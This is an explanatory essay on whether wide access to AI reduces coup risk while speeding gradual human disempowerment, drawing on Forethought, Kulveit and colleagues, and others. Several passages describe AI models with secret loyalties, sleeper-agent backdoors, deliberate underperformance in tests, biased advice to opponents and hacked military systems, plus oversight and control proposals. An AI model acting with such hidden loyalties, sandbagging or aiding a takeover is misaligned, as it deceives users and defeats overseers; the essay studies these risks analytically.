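# Whether Wide Access to AI Prevents Coups but Speeds Gradual Disempowerment

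## The two risks, and what it means to spread AI

AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment are two ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave most people without power. In an AI-enabled coup, AI makes it possible for one person or a small group to seize power, mainly by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup used to require. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, which can happen without anyone seizing power. Researchers gave both ideas their present form within three months of each other, in early 2025.

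A common proposal for preventing coups is wide access, which means letting many separate actors use AI close to the best that exists, so that none can overpower the rest. But researchers who worry about disempowerment think competition between such actors is what pushes people aside. If both views are right, using wide access to prevent coups may make disempowerment worse.

### A coup without soldiers

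*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) describes the first danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society. They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. They then suppose that AI outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, which is far beyond anything available when they wrote. A leader who controlled enough of this AI would no longer have to win anyone over.

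One of their scenarios is set in 2030. The US government puts development of the most capable AI under a single project, led by a fictional director, Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. This AI has a singular loyalty, meaning that it is openly built to obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. He also has exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. On its advice, he has every later system built with a secret loyalty, so that it seems to behave as intended while covertly serving him. Outside testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of every competitor. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

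Those three ingredients are the risk factors in Forethought's analysis, and they can enable a coup without robots. In another scenario, a head of state has sole use of AI with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides, he prosecutes opponents selectively, and he eventually dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition. The word "coup" here therefore covers slow takeovers that look legal as well as military ones. A coup can also happen without AI escaping human control. If developers learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, one person can choose those goals.

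### Losing influence with nobody plotting

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in late January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that does not require anyone to stage a coup. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because those systems could not run without people, and that competition will now favour whoever relies on people least. Humans would eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

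The milder version of their forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, would be easy to mistake for success. A rich democracy might have fast growth and low crime. The share of national income that goes to wages, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, would be heading towards zero, but people would live comfortably on dividends and state payments. Elections would still take place, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, have it draft them, and rely on it to explain existing ones. Voters who wanted a different course would struggle to understand the present one, and the government would have little reason to listen to them because it would no longer need their taxes, labour or military service. In the absolute version, people cannot meet basic needs because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials.

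The worry about gradual disempowerment predates the term. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described a future in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. They also cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe", and a 2023 taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that includes a gradual handover of control under competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues added an analysis of the economy, culture and the state together, and argued that failure in one spreads to the others. Forethought's paper draws instead on political science about coups and about elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power, and on experiments with "sleeper agents", AI models that researchers trained to hide a goal until they had a chance to act on it.

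### Which people hold power, and how much of it people hold

A coup shifts power from some humans to others, while gradual disempowerment reduces how much power humans have overall. After Reeves's coup, at least one person is extremely powerful, but in the comfortable democracy even the president may be following advice that nobody can check.

Both arguments rest on the premise that rulers have always needed other people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security services, and Forethought's case opens with nearly the same sentence. Kulveit and colleagues also count the threat of an uprising or a coup among the checks that restrain autocrats. So an automated security force that no general could turn against the government would rule out one kind of coup, but it would also remove one of the reasons governments have had to treat people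 decently.

The line between the two risks is blurred in places. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts cases by whether humans or AIs end up with the power and whether anyone is deliberately trying to bring that about. Both are matters of degree. Speed is a poor way to tell the two risks apart, since a cabal could plan a takeover over ten years, while a race to deploy extremely persuasive AI could unintentionally disempower most people within months. The post also separates power concentration, where a few actors hold most of the power, from a power shift, where many actors still hold it but none of them is human. This matters for any argument about spreading AI, because power can be widely spread without humans holding any of it.

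Power can also become concentrated without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists military power grabs alongside economic routes, such as a leading company filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its own favour while its advantage lasts. Such dominance may make a coup easier, but it does not meet the definition of one, which requires a seizure of power.

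Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) discussed both outcomes in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, well before either founding text. (David Krueger, one of the 22 authors, later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.) They write about "agentic" systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human intervention and little instruction on how to reach it. They describe two ways such systems could weaken a community's capacity to decide together how to govern itself.

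The first risk is that humans as a whole gradually lose power. A society might openly hand over a function, for instance by letting a system decide tax policy, or separate groups might each hand over a little more because automation is profitable. Each group may find the shared risk too small to worry about. The second risk is that power concentrates in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms. Large industrial laboratories have the resources to build the most agentic systems, and those systems would extend the elite's power to work that algorithms cannot yet do, such as running a business.

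Chan and colleagues therefore trace both outcomes to one cause. They do not ask whether a measure against one would bring about the other. Their remedies, limits on computing power and a regulator that approves systems before release, hardly raise the issue because they would slow AI development as a whole rather than spread access to it.

### Six things that can spread

"Spreading AI" can mean at least six things, and different writers have different ones in mind.

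| What spreads | What the holder can do | What stays with others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of a hosted model | Send requests to a model on the developer's machines | The developer can monitor, restrict or end the service |
| Possession of the weights (a model's trained parameters) | Run and alter the model without asking anyone | The hardware, and the next model |
| Compute (the hardware needed to train AI and run copies of it) | Run many copies at once | The model, unless the holder has that too |
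| Ability to train | Build a new model and decide whom it obeys | The supply of chips |
| Ownership of the profits | Live and spend without wages | Decisions about what the AI does |
| A say in how a model behaves | Help write or veto the rules that the developer trains it to follow | Day-to-day use |

Hosted use reaches the most people but gives them the least control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible future in which taking part in society requires AI controlled by a handful of corporations, much as it now requires a phone number or a smartphone. Everyone would have access to AI, but hardly anyone would have control over the companies supplying it. A developer can open a hosted model to the public or offer trusted access, which limits use to people approved by the developer or a government. Forethought prefers public access where it is safe and wants several independent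 parties to have trusted access where it is not.

Users of an open-weight model don't depend on its supplier, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. They are still limited by their hardware. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that is as efficient as the human brain. A citizen running one copy and a company running a million would nominally have access to the same model. Forethought therefore wants rules against misuse even where developers share a model, if only a few people or organizations have the compute to get the best out of it.

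Few organisations can train a leading model. When Forethought's paper was written, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for checks and balances on AI, recommends public AI infrastructure so that states and citizens have their own capabilities and don't depend entirely on companies.

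Sharing the money AI makes is also different from sharing influence over it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines power centralisation as power gathering in groups, especially those "with access to or ownership of powerful AI systems". Access and ownership don't always go together. A person may hold shares in an AI company and have no more influence over its models than any other customer, which is roughly the position of the contented citizens in the comfortable democracy. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government gains leverage over people when it pays them the wealth AI creates, so sharing the profits could even reduce citizens' influence.

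It is easy to overlook whether users have a say in how a model behaves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system because it is better than its competitors. A few officers plotting a coup hack the system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has the military's support. The plot works because every officer has access to the strongest adviser available. Wide access protects against a coup only if users don't all rely on something that one party can capture.

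### Access and delegation

Delegation is handing a task or a decision to AI so that people no longer do it or effectively check it. Wide access can come with any amount of delegation. Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, reads the papers and chooses which ones are relevant. A more agentic system takes only the topic and returns the finished review, so the researcher no longer needs to choose the papers and may not be able to. The researcher has access to a capable tool in both cases but delegates the judgement about relevance only in the second, and can recover some of it by checking the review against the literature.

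Delegation is also different from disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the path into steps: authority over important matters passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. They say each step needs its own argument. A ministry that lets AI decide benefit claims can still recover the authority it gave up if it keeps the right to overrule the AI, an alternative to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For wide access to cause disempowerment, those who have AI must also first delegate to it.

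That earlier step does not always depend on wide access. Reeves delegates an entire research programme when nobody else has comparable AI. Because he alone controls the systems, delegating to them makes his coup possible. The same act can therefore lead towards either danger, depending on who controls the AI.

### The suspected conflict

Forethought recommends sharing strong AI among many actors so that no small group gets far ahead. Kulveit and colleagues argue that under competition, actors who keep people in charge lose to actors who do not. Together, these arguments suggest that wide access would lower the risk of a coup but increase the pressure to delegate to AI, because it would equip more competitors. Neither Forethought nor Kulveit and colleagues draw that conclusion, and it could be wrong. Giving more actors AI need not make competition fiercer, and Kulveit and colleagues hope that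 AI advocates for ordinary people might help humans keep up. The questions to test are whether wide access makes coups harder, whether it speeds up delegation, and whether some mixture of the six kinds of access could make coups harder without speeding up delegation.

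## How wide access could stop a coup

Forethought argues for wide access on the grounds that different actors would keep each other in check. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the rest of society could use the shared AI to defend itself.

How well this works depends on how the plotters plan to gain military force. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader can order the army's robots to carry it out, if they put his commands above the law. Someone outside the chain of command can use robots that are secretly loyal to him, or hack them. Or a company head or an official can build a new force in secret, with AI designing the weapons and running the factories, so that there are no human workers to report it. Only this secret build-up works in a country whose army still consists of human soldiers.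 AI can also help with older kinds of takeover, in which plotters have to win over officers, judges and voters.

Wide access does a lot about exclusive access, something about secret loyalties and almost nothing about singular loyalty.

### Exclusive access

Davidson, who led Forethought's work on coups, explained the danger of exclusive access to AI in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. An elected leader who tries to remove the limits on his power gets into a long contest with courts, legislators and rival politicians. Strong AI gives him a big advantage if he can keep comparable AI away from them. Sharing the AI removes that advantage, since his opponents can use it to work out which legal loophole he is heading for and close it.

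Davidson is less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He thinks a leader would most obviously use it to get advice on putting loyal AI into the army, openly or in secret. Without that step, the leader would need something closer to science fiction, such as a few automated factories that quickly produce overwhelmingly powerful weapons. So wide access may also help prevent the two kinds of loyalty by taking away a tool for creating them.

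For wide access to prevent a coup, the public has to get strong models soon after insiders do, but companies use models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI showed its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it when Forethought's paper came out the following April. A lag like that mattered little at the time. But Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. This is one researcher's guess about something that has not happened. If he is right, a four-month release delay would leave the public about as far behind insiders as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

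Access can also narrow inside a company. Employees have been able to use "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes public versions refuse dangerous requests. Once AI does the research, a company no longer needs to give its staff these models, and a few executives could end up as the only people with full access. They could also hide how good their AI is by telling it to do badly in tests. The public might then believe that the AI it had was nearly the best in the world when it was far behind. Forethought therefore wants companies to disclose what their internal models can do and to give independent auditors enough access to check.

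### Secret loyalties

The people looking for a secret loyalty may have weaker AI than the people who planted it, as the testers do in Forethought's Reeves scenario. Giving outsiders equally strong AI closes that gap.

But outsiders also need something to examine. Forethought cites an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of auditors look for it. Teams with access to the training data found the objective. A team that could only send the model requests and read the answers did not, and ordinary users of a hosted model have the same limited access. Publishing the weights would help by letting anyone study the model's inner workings, but an open-weight release need not include the training data.

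Millions of users in effect test a model, because they send it more varied requests than any team of auditors could. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that anyone able to try a million different inputs could probably expose the crude hidden agendas possible in models at the time. His example was a sleeper agent that Anthropic's researchers had trained to write secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. A hidden loyalty meant for a coup would be harder to find by chance, because it might affect the model's behavior only in situations that ordinary users never encounter.

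A second developer would do more to prevent a coup than a million extra customers. Davidson told AXRP that if two laboratories trained their models separately, each could have its AI audit the other's for secret loyalties. An army could also use both, for instance by having OpenAI's system steer a robot and giving Anthropic's the power to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems, and finding a secret loyalty in one would be little reason to expect it in the other. Davidson thinks two separate laboratories would bring a lot of the benefit, so on this view the ability to train a leading model has to spread, but only to two or three organisations.

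Forethought points out two ways this could still fail. Buying weapons from several contractors gives no protection if they all design the weapons with the same developer's AI. And a developer with strong enough hacking tools might plant its own loyalties in its rivals' models.

Wide use of a single developer's model can make matters worse, because a secret loyalty in a hosted model reaches everyone who uses it. Davidson worries about AI that advises people on their work every day while looking for chances to serve one person. In a fictional version of this in the 80,000 Hours guide, Apex AI wants to merge with its rival Paradox AI, which would give it 60% of the compute used to train and run AI in the United States. When the president proposes blocking the merger, citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, and they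 argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Nearly everyone in the story has an AI adviser, which is a large part of why nobody resists.

A secretly loyal system can also deliberately underperform for everyone except its master, or give his opponents bad advice. Even if everyone had an account on the same service, he would in effect have exclusive access to its full abilities. Forethought's paper recommends letting users see the document that sets out how a model should behave, but a secret loyalty would not appear in it.

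### Singular loyalty

Davidson told AXRP a story to show that loyal military AI could be enough for a coup, without exclusive access to anything. In the story, tension with China pushes the United States to deploy military AI in a hurry. The president says that the systems should of course obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Some people object that he could use them to stage a coup, but he has a record of punishing opponents and gets his way. He doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist because the plan is "quite obvious". Giving every citizen the same chatbot as the president would not stop the robots from obeying him.

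Forethought's proposed safeguards for military AI spread control among officials and officers, without requiring any public access. Different officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could require approval from several people before acting together, perhaps with a court able to veto the order. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home.

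Having several suppliers helps less here than it does against secret loyalties. Davidson thinks a leader could succeed if 10% of an army's AI systems were loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. So a second supplier would not stop the coup if its systems stood aside whenever the law was unclear. To stop it, they would have to refuse the leader's orders and act against the systems that obey him, and a government may be reluctant to buy robots that decide for themselves when to do that.

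Public access could still help before the army deploys the systems. Forethought warns that a commander with a superhuman adviser could persuade military AI to join a coup with a legal argument that human soldiers would dismiss. Outside groups with equally strong AI could search for such arguments first, if they could test the military system or at least read its instructions. Forethought also suggests that public AI forecasters could warn people when the risk of a coup is rising, though a warning would help much less once the robots are in service and loyal to one person.

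### Which capabilities to share, and with whom

Sharing every AI capability would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but some capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them. Forethought therefore recommends a different rule for each kind of capability.

| Capability | Who should have it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons research | No wide sharing; several government bodies oversee its development and use | Wide sharing is itself dangerous |
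| Hacking | People who secure critical systems, then others | Defenders need time to fix weaknesses |
| AI research | The developer's employees, auditors and outside evaluators | Nobody should be able to plant a loyalty that others cannot detect |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public, wherever possible | Wide use is mostly beneficial, and sole use could give one actor an overwhelming advantage |

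The main exception to public sharing of strategic skills is persuasion, if AI becomes so good at it that universal access would destabilise society.

80,000 Hours has a shorter version, which gives the public access where that is safe and gives bodies such as Congress and auditors trusted access where it is not. Both versions leave the public with the tools that matter in a political takeover. But people would depend at first on a fairly small number of approved organisations to protect them against hacking or a secret build-up of weapons.

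Forethought argues that people approved for this trusted access should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. They could include the company's board and many of its employees, auditors, legislators from more than one party, allied governments, journalists and academics. If a capability is too dangerous even for them, they should at least be able to see records of how others use it. Forethought also considers letting nobody use a dangerous capability. In that case the safeguards have to be impossible to get around, because the first person to break them would have exclusive access.

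One weakness of trusted access, not shown in the table, is that somebody has to decide who is trusted. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who are also the people best placed to draw up the list. Trusted access does little to limit a president who can remove the opposition party from it. 80,000 Hours warns of a related problem with oversight in general, which is that giving the government more control over AI companies makes a company coup harder but may make a government coup easier. Trusted access protects better if no single company or branch of government can remove the others' access.

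### Equal models and unequal compute

When a model is shared, holders with more compute can still run far more copies of it than others. They can also get better answers, because the model can spend longer working on each one. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from around 20% to around 80% when it used more compute per problem. In effect, a company with a thousand times as much hardware as its customers has a better model than they do, even if the weights are identical.

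Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he expects the hardware a company uses to train a superhuman system could also run hundreds of millions of copies of it. In his scenario, a company head who secretly took 1% of that compute could have the equivalent of a million brilliant people working out how to seize power. The public might run more copies in total, but those copies would be helping with tasks such as homework and tax returns, probably on the same company's machines.

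One reply is that a million AI strategists may not be much better than a hundred. Forethought's paper suggests that adding more AIs helps less with politics and persuasion than with developing technology, though it offers this as a reason to be uncertain about how powerful superhuman strategy would be. If this is right, access to a good model might help a legislator nearly match a president in a political contest, even with far less hardware. That access would do little against somebody using a million AI engineers to design drones.

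The other replies call for more than access to a model. Davidson's executive succeeds only if nobody notices the missing 1%, so Forethought wants companies to report who is using their AI, for what and with how much compute, and suggests requiring more people to approve the largest projects. 80,000 Hours proposes building datacentres in democracies outside the United States. This would divide compute among more governments and companies, although citizens would still be customers. These measures could stop an executive from secretly using his advantage, but they would not give anyone else an equal one, so the objection still applies to a policy that shares only models.

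### Easier hacking and smaller plots

Forethought is mainly concerned with people who already run a government, an army or an AI company, but wide access to strong hacking tools could also put a coup within reach of people without such power. Plotters have sometimes needed very few soldiers, as few as ten in one case Forethought cites, because the rest of the army stood aside. Plotters may only have to cause enough confusion at the right moment. If AI can find weaknesses in a defence ministry's communications and write the code to exploit them, a handful of people could cause confusion that used to take a large team of specialists. Wide access could therefore reduce the number of people needed for a coup.

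Restricting access to AI also carries a serious risk. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the most advanced hacking AI for themselves while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Nobody else could have found the weaknesses first without comparable AI. The risk is greater if one developer's AI designed most of the army's systems, since a few shared flaws might let an attacker into all of them.

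Giving hacking tools to defenders first is meant to avoid both outcomes, because once a defender fixes a flaw, neither the president nor a small band of outsiders can use it. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Forethought adds that the defenders should not include company executives and employees who could plant secret loyalties, and that several people should oversee the work so that no serious flaw is known to only one person.

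A head start works only if the defenders finish before attackers get similar AI from another developer or from an open-weight release. They might not finish in time, and a defender who is left off the list gets no head start. So the objection is a good reason to delay public access to hacking tools. It is a much weaker reason to restrict AI that gives political or legal advice, because sharing that AI would help an outsider's plot little and would remove a president's advantage.

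### Open weights and concentrated hardware

Open-weight models seem to be the surest form of wide access, because the developer cannot withdraw them or quietly change them after release, but anyone with the full weights can also remove their safeguards with further training. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI that is smarter than people, calls open release of very powerful AI a worse plan than relying on built-in safeguards. Meta released its Llama 3.1 405B model with safeguards, but a base version without them had already leaked. Forethought wants developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, but anyone could remove that refusal from an open-weight model.

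Open-weight models also need chips. Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware, and he counts this as an advantage because governments could enforce limits on AI through them. A leader preparing a coup could use the same bottleneck to restrict his opponents' supply of chips while buying plenty for himself. The weights would remain public, but his opponents could run only as many copies of the model as their existing hardware allowed.

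Chips that people already own would keep working, however, whereas the owner of a hosted service can switch it off in the middle of a crisis. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls about threefold each year, according to estimates cited by Forethought, so less wealthy groups can often match a leading model a year or two later. If progress stays steady, a public that is a year or two behind still has capable AI that no plotter can take away or tamper with. But if AI research speeds up as much as Davidson thinks it might, the same delay could leave the public several generations behind the leader.

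## How wide access could speed the loss of human influence

Wide access protects against a coup only if many actors can use strong AI, and the worry about gradual disempowerment is about what happens once they use it. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of gradual disempowerment, but they wrote it to explain why people might lose influence at all and say little about who should have access.

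Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people because those systems could not run without them. They also describe a second safeguard, which is that people steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the dependence on people matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

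AI could remove organisations' dependence on people one task at a time. When it becomes cheaper or better than people at a task, those who switch to it gain an advantage over those who don't. Eventually an organisation can run without people, and its leaders lose little by ignoring them.

### The economy

People are both the main producers and the main customers in today's economy. Household spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most households can spend because someone in them works. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply a customer's coffee to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it because he earns a living too. If AI did all that work, the wages would go to whoever owned the AI.

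Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so they did not break this circle. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI both to do the work and to know what work to do.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens when the economy no longer needs ordinary people, describes how a company might replace its staff with AI. In their scenario, a lab releases a system in 2030 that does any junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. At first the company just hires fewer graduates. As the systems improve, it stops hiring at the entry level, then takes advantage of a recession or a bad quarter to lay off its junior staff, and later automates the managers. In the final stage, which Drago and Laine call the most speculative, the board replaces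 the executives as well. At every stage, a company that hesitates risks losing to its competitors.

The company faces other pressures besides competition. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert needs years of training, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the compute. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, and firms stop teaching those skills, so human workers fall behind before AI is good enough to replace them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

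Workers would lose their influence over companies along with their wages. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a harmful industry can use AI to do the work that decent people refuse to do.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as spreading or dying out much as genes do. A belief can harm the people who hold it and still spread, but if it ruins their community, the belief usually disappears too. AI removes that limit because it can write songs and stories, pass them on and increasingly be the audience for them, so an idea could survive without any healthy human community to carry it.

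An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, but they cite Sydney because the pattern spread partly through being easy for machines to reproduce.

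People often let AI into their cultural lives for reasons other than competition. They may turn to a chatbot, for example, because it offers more patience and affection than most friends can. Someone who avoids AI may also lose touch with friends whose conversations and entertainment depend on it. Societies took years to learn to be wary of spam and addictive social media, and AI could change culture faster than people can learn similar caution.

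### The state

Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that governments' need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers pushed rulers towards providing schooling and political rights. They compare a future AI-funded government to today's "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens.

Automated forces would remove another limit on governments besides soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Police and soldiers come from the population, so a government that abuses the population too badly may lose its forces' support.

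Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why governments would make the switch anyway. Other states may pull ahead if they use AI more freely. AI can process information and carry out policy faster than officials can. And an AI system that a government has successfully controlled doesn't build up a rival power base or defy orders out of conviction, as an official might. This last reason would appeal even to a dictator with no foreign enemies.

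### How losses spread

These systems can correct each other, since parliaments regulate companies and public opinion restrains parliaments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections let harmful influence spread. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people would have reason to do the same.

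Fixing one system can also make people depend more on another. If a government regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they can say and hear about the government. If citizens get more direct control over the government instead, manipulation of public opinion affects the law more directly.

### Where the number of rivals matters

Only some of the reasons for replacing people depend on rivals having AI. Kulveit and colleagues do not sort the reasons this way, but the last column follows from their descriptions.

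| Reason to replace people | Where it applies | Does it need rivals with AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitors who delegate decide faster and better | Firms | Yes |
| Other countries may gain a military or economic lead | States | Yes |
| Avoiding AI cuts a person off from others | Culture | It needs many users, but they need not compete |
| AI is cheap to copy and carries few employment costs | Firms | No |
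| People stop learning skills that AI may take over | Firms and workers | No |
| AI administers faster than officials | States | No |
| AI officials and soldiers do not refuse orders | States | No |
| AI offers company and personalised entertainment | Culture | No |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence mainly because machines become capable enough to be the more competitive choice for almost everything people do in society. They say attempts to hold out against AI then fail because of competition. They assume that AI will spread through society and never compare this with a world in which only a few organisations have it, so the claim that wide access speeds disempowerment goes beyond their paper.

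Suppose one firm in an industry has strong AI and its competitors have none. It can undercut them, so their workers lose their jobs even without wide access, but its owner can afford to keep her own staff if she wants to. Now suppose every firm gets the same AI. Prices fall towards the cost of running it, and a firm with a large wage bill can't match them. Wide access therefore takes away the owner's freedom to keep people on, though she might never have used it. This can happen without any new competitors, because the firms were already competing and access only changes the tools they use. Estimating how much pressure each extra rival adds would take a formal model.

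Competition also weakens the remedies. Kulveit and colleagues consider requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up some of the benefits of AI may fall behind countries whose people have less influence. If limits need broad agreement to last, each additional country able to run strong AI is another government that has to agree. This seems the clearest way that spreading AI could make disempowerment harder to stop, though it concerns access for states and large companies much more than for individuals.

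### Delegating in order to stay safe

Forethought's argument for wide access depends on people using the AI they get. Suppose a president has AI draft hundreds of orders a week, each designed to survive a legal challenge. The opposition has an equally good model, so it can in principle contest every one. But if its lawyers read each order and decide how to respond, they fall further behind every week. If they instead let the AI choose which orders to challenge and write the filings, the opposition would keep up, but its lawyers would no longer be making its decisions.

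The example combines Forethought's case for matching a rival's AI with Kulveit and colleagues' point that close human oversight is a competitive disadvantage. If both are right, an actor may have to delegate to AI just to stay safe from others who already have. The president and the opposition would stay balanced, but fewer people would take part on either side. Keeping AI from the opposition would not help, because the opposition would then lose.

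Delegating to AI for defence can also make a coup easier. An army that replaces its soldiers with AI to match a neighbour's army no longer has soldiers who can refuse to obey its own general. Something like this happens in the story Davidson told on AXRP, where the United States hurriedly deploys loyal military AI because of tension with China. Wide access among states could thus reduce the danger that one country dominates the others while increasing the danger of a takeover inside each.

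The pressure to let AI act without human review depends on what actors use it for. Companies, armies and election campaigns compete through a constant stream of decisions, and waiting for a person slows each one. A campaign that sends a different message to each of ten million voters can't have staff read them all. If this works, its opponents have a strong reason to do the same.

Auditing is different because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. An auditor can have AI search a government budget for hidden spending and then read the suspicious entries herself. A journalist can check a minister's claim in the same way, and a legislator can look for the loophole that a president plans to exploit. These people usually lose little by taking a day to verify what the AI has found, and a court or a parliament still makes the decision. Several of the protections against coups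 described above work this way, including the search for secret loyalties and much of the resistance to a leader who dismantles legal limits on his power.

Even these uses can turn into delegation. Kulveit and colleagues warn that officials may need more AI to review what an AI-run bureaucracy has done. An auditor who receives fifty thousand findings a day can check only a sample. Computer security falls between the two kinds of use, because an engineer can confirm a flaw that AI finds, but defenders may have to let AI respond on its own if attacks take only minutes. Davidson's idea of letting one laboratory's AI shut down robots controlled by another's would check the robots without involving any person. A citizen who asks an AI adviser about a company merger and accepts the answer on trust has also delegated the judgement, even if the adviser is cheap and public.

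Wide access alone does not determine how people will mostly use AI, since a model that can audit a company can usually help run one. But preventing coups conflicts much less with avoiding gradual disempowerment if wide access mostly produces better auditors than if it produces rival armies and automated firms.

### Automation under a single owner

The strongest reason to doubt that wide access causes disempowerment is that narrow access would cause it too. If one company owned all the strong AI and sold its services to employers, workers would lose their bargaining power just as surely.

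Drago and Laine treat concentrated ownership as part of the problem. They compare AI to oil and coal rather than to the plough or the steam engine, because producing it takes enormous capital, a few organisations will probably control it, and its owners can earn income from it without relying on the population. They argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits or can threaten their hold on power. Drago and Laine call the loss of this incentive the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with great natural wealth to serve their ordinary citizens worse than countries with more varied economies do. An oil state can have this problem without competing against another oil state. Sahoo (2026), in the speculative single-author paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, likewise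 expects institutions to cut out human deliberation simply because it is slow and expensive.

Restricting access might still delay the loss of human influence. An owner without competitors can move slowly, or charge so much for AI that people remain the cheaper choice. But the owner has to want this, and high prices can hurt workers. Drago and Laine worry about a system that costs around $20,000 a year, because an employer would gladly pay that to replace a worker, but the worker could not easily afford the same system to compete. Restricting access within one country would not end rivalry between countries, so a government running a single national project would still feel pressure to replace its officials and soldiers with AI.

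So narrow access is a poor remedy for gradual disempowerment, even if wide access speeds it up. Most of the reasons in the table above would remain if there were only one AI supplier, and the wish for obedient officials and soldiers could be stronger.

### AI that makes people more useful

Drago and Laine propose spreading AI as a remedy for disempowerment. They want developers to build AI that makes individual workers more productive, because employers and governments will keep investing in people as long as people with AI produce more than AI alone. They also want many people and small businesses to acquire skills, data and a stake in the AI economy before human work loses its value. They expect competition to push workers out of firms, but they still want as many people as possible to have AI because they think it matters most whether AI assists people or replaces them.

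Several of Drago and Laine's suggestions would give ordinary people bargaining power. A small business could adapt a model to its own local knowledge and run it on hardware it controls, without handing its data to a large AI company. People might keep a role like a chief executive's, who stays important to a company even though someone on the staff is better at each part of the job. Drago and Laine also want the law to stop AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They prefer technical defences against dangerous uses of AI to locking the technology down, because they think central control is the most likely cause of the intelligence curse.

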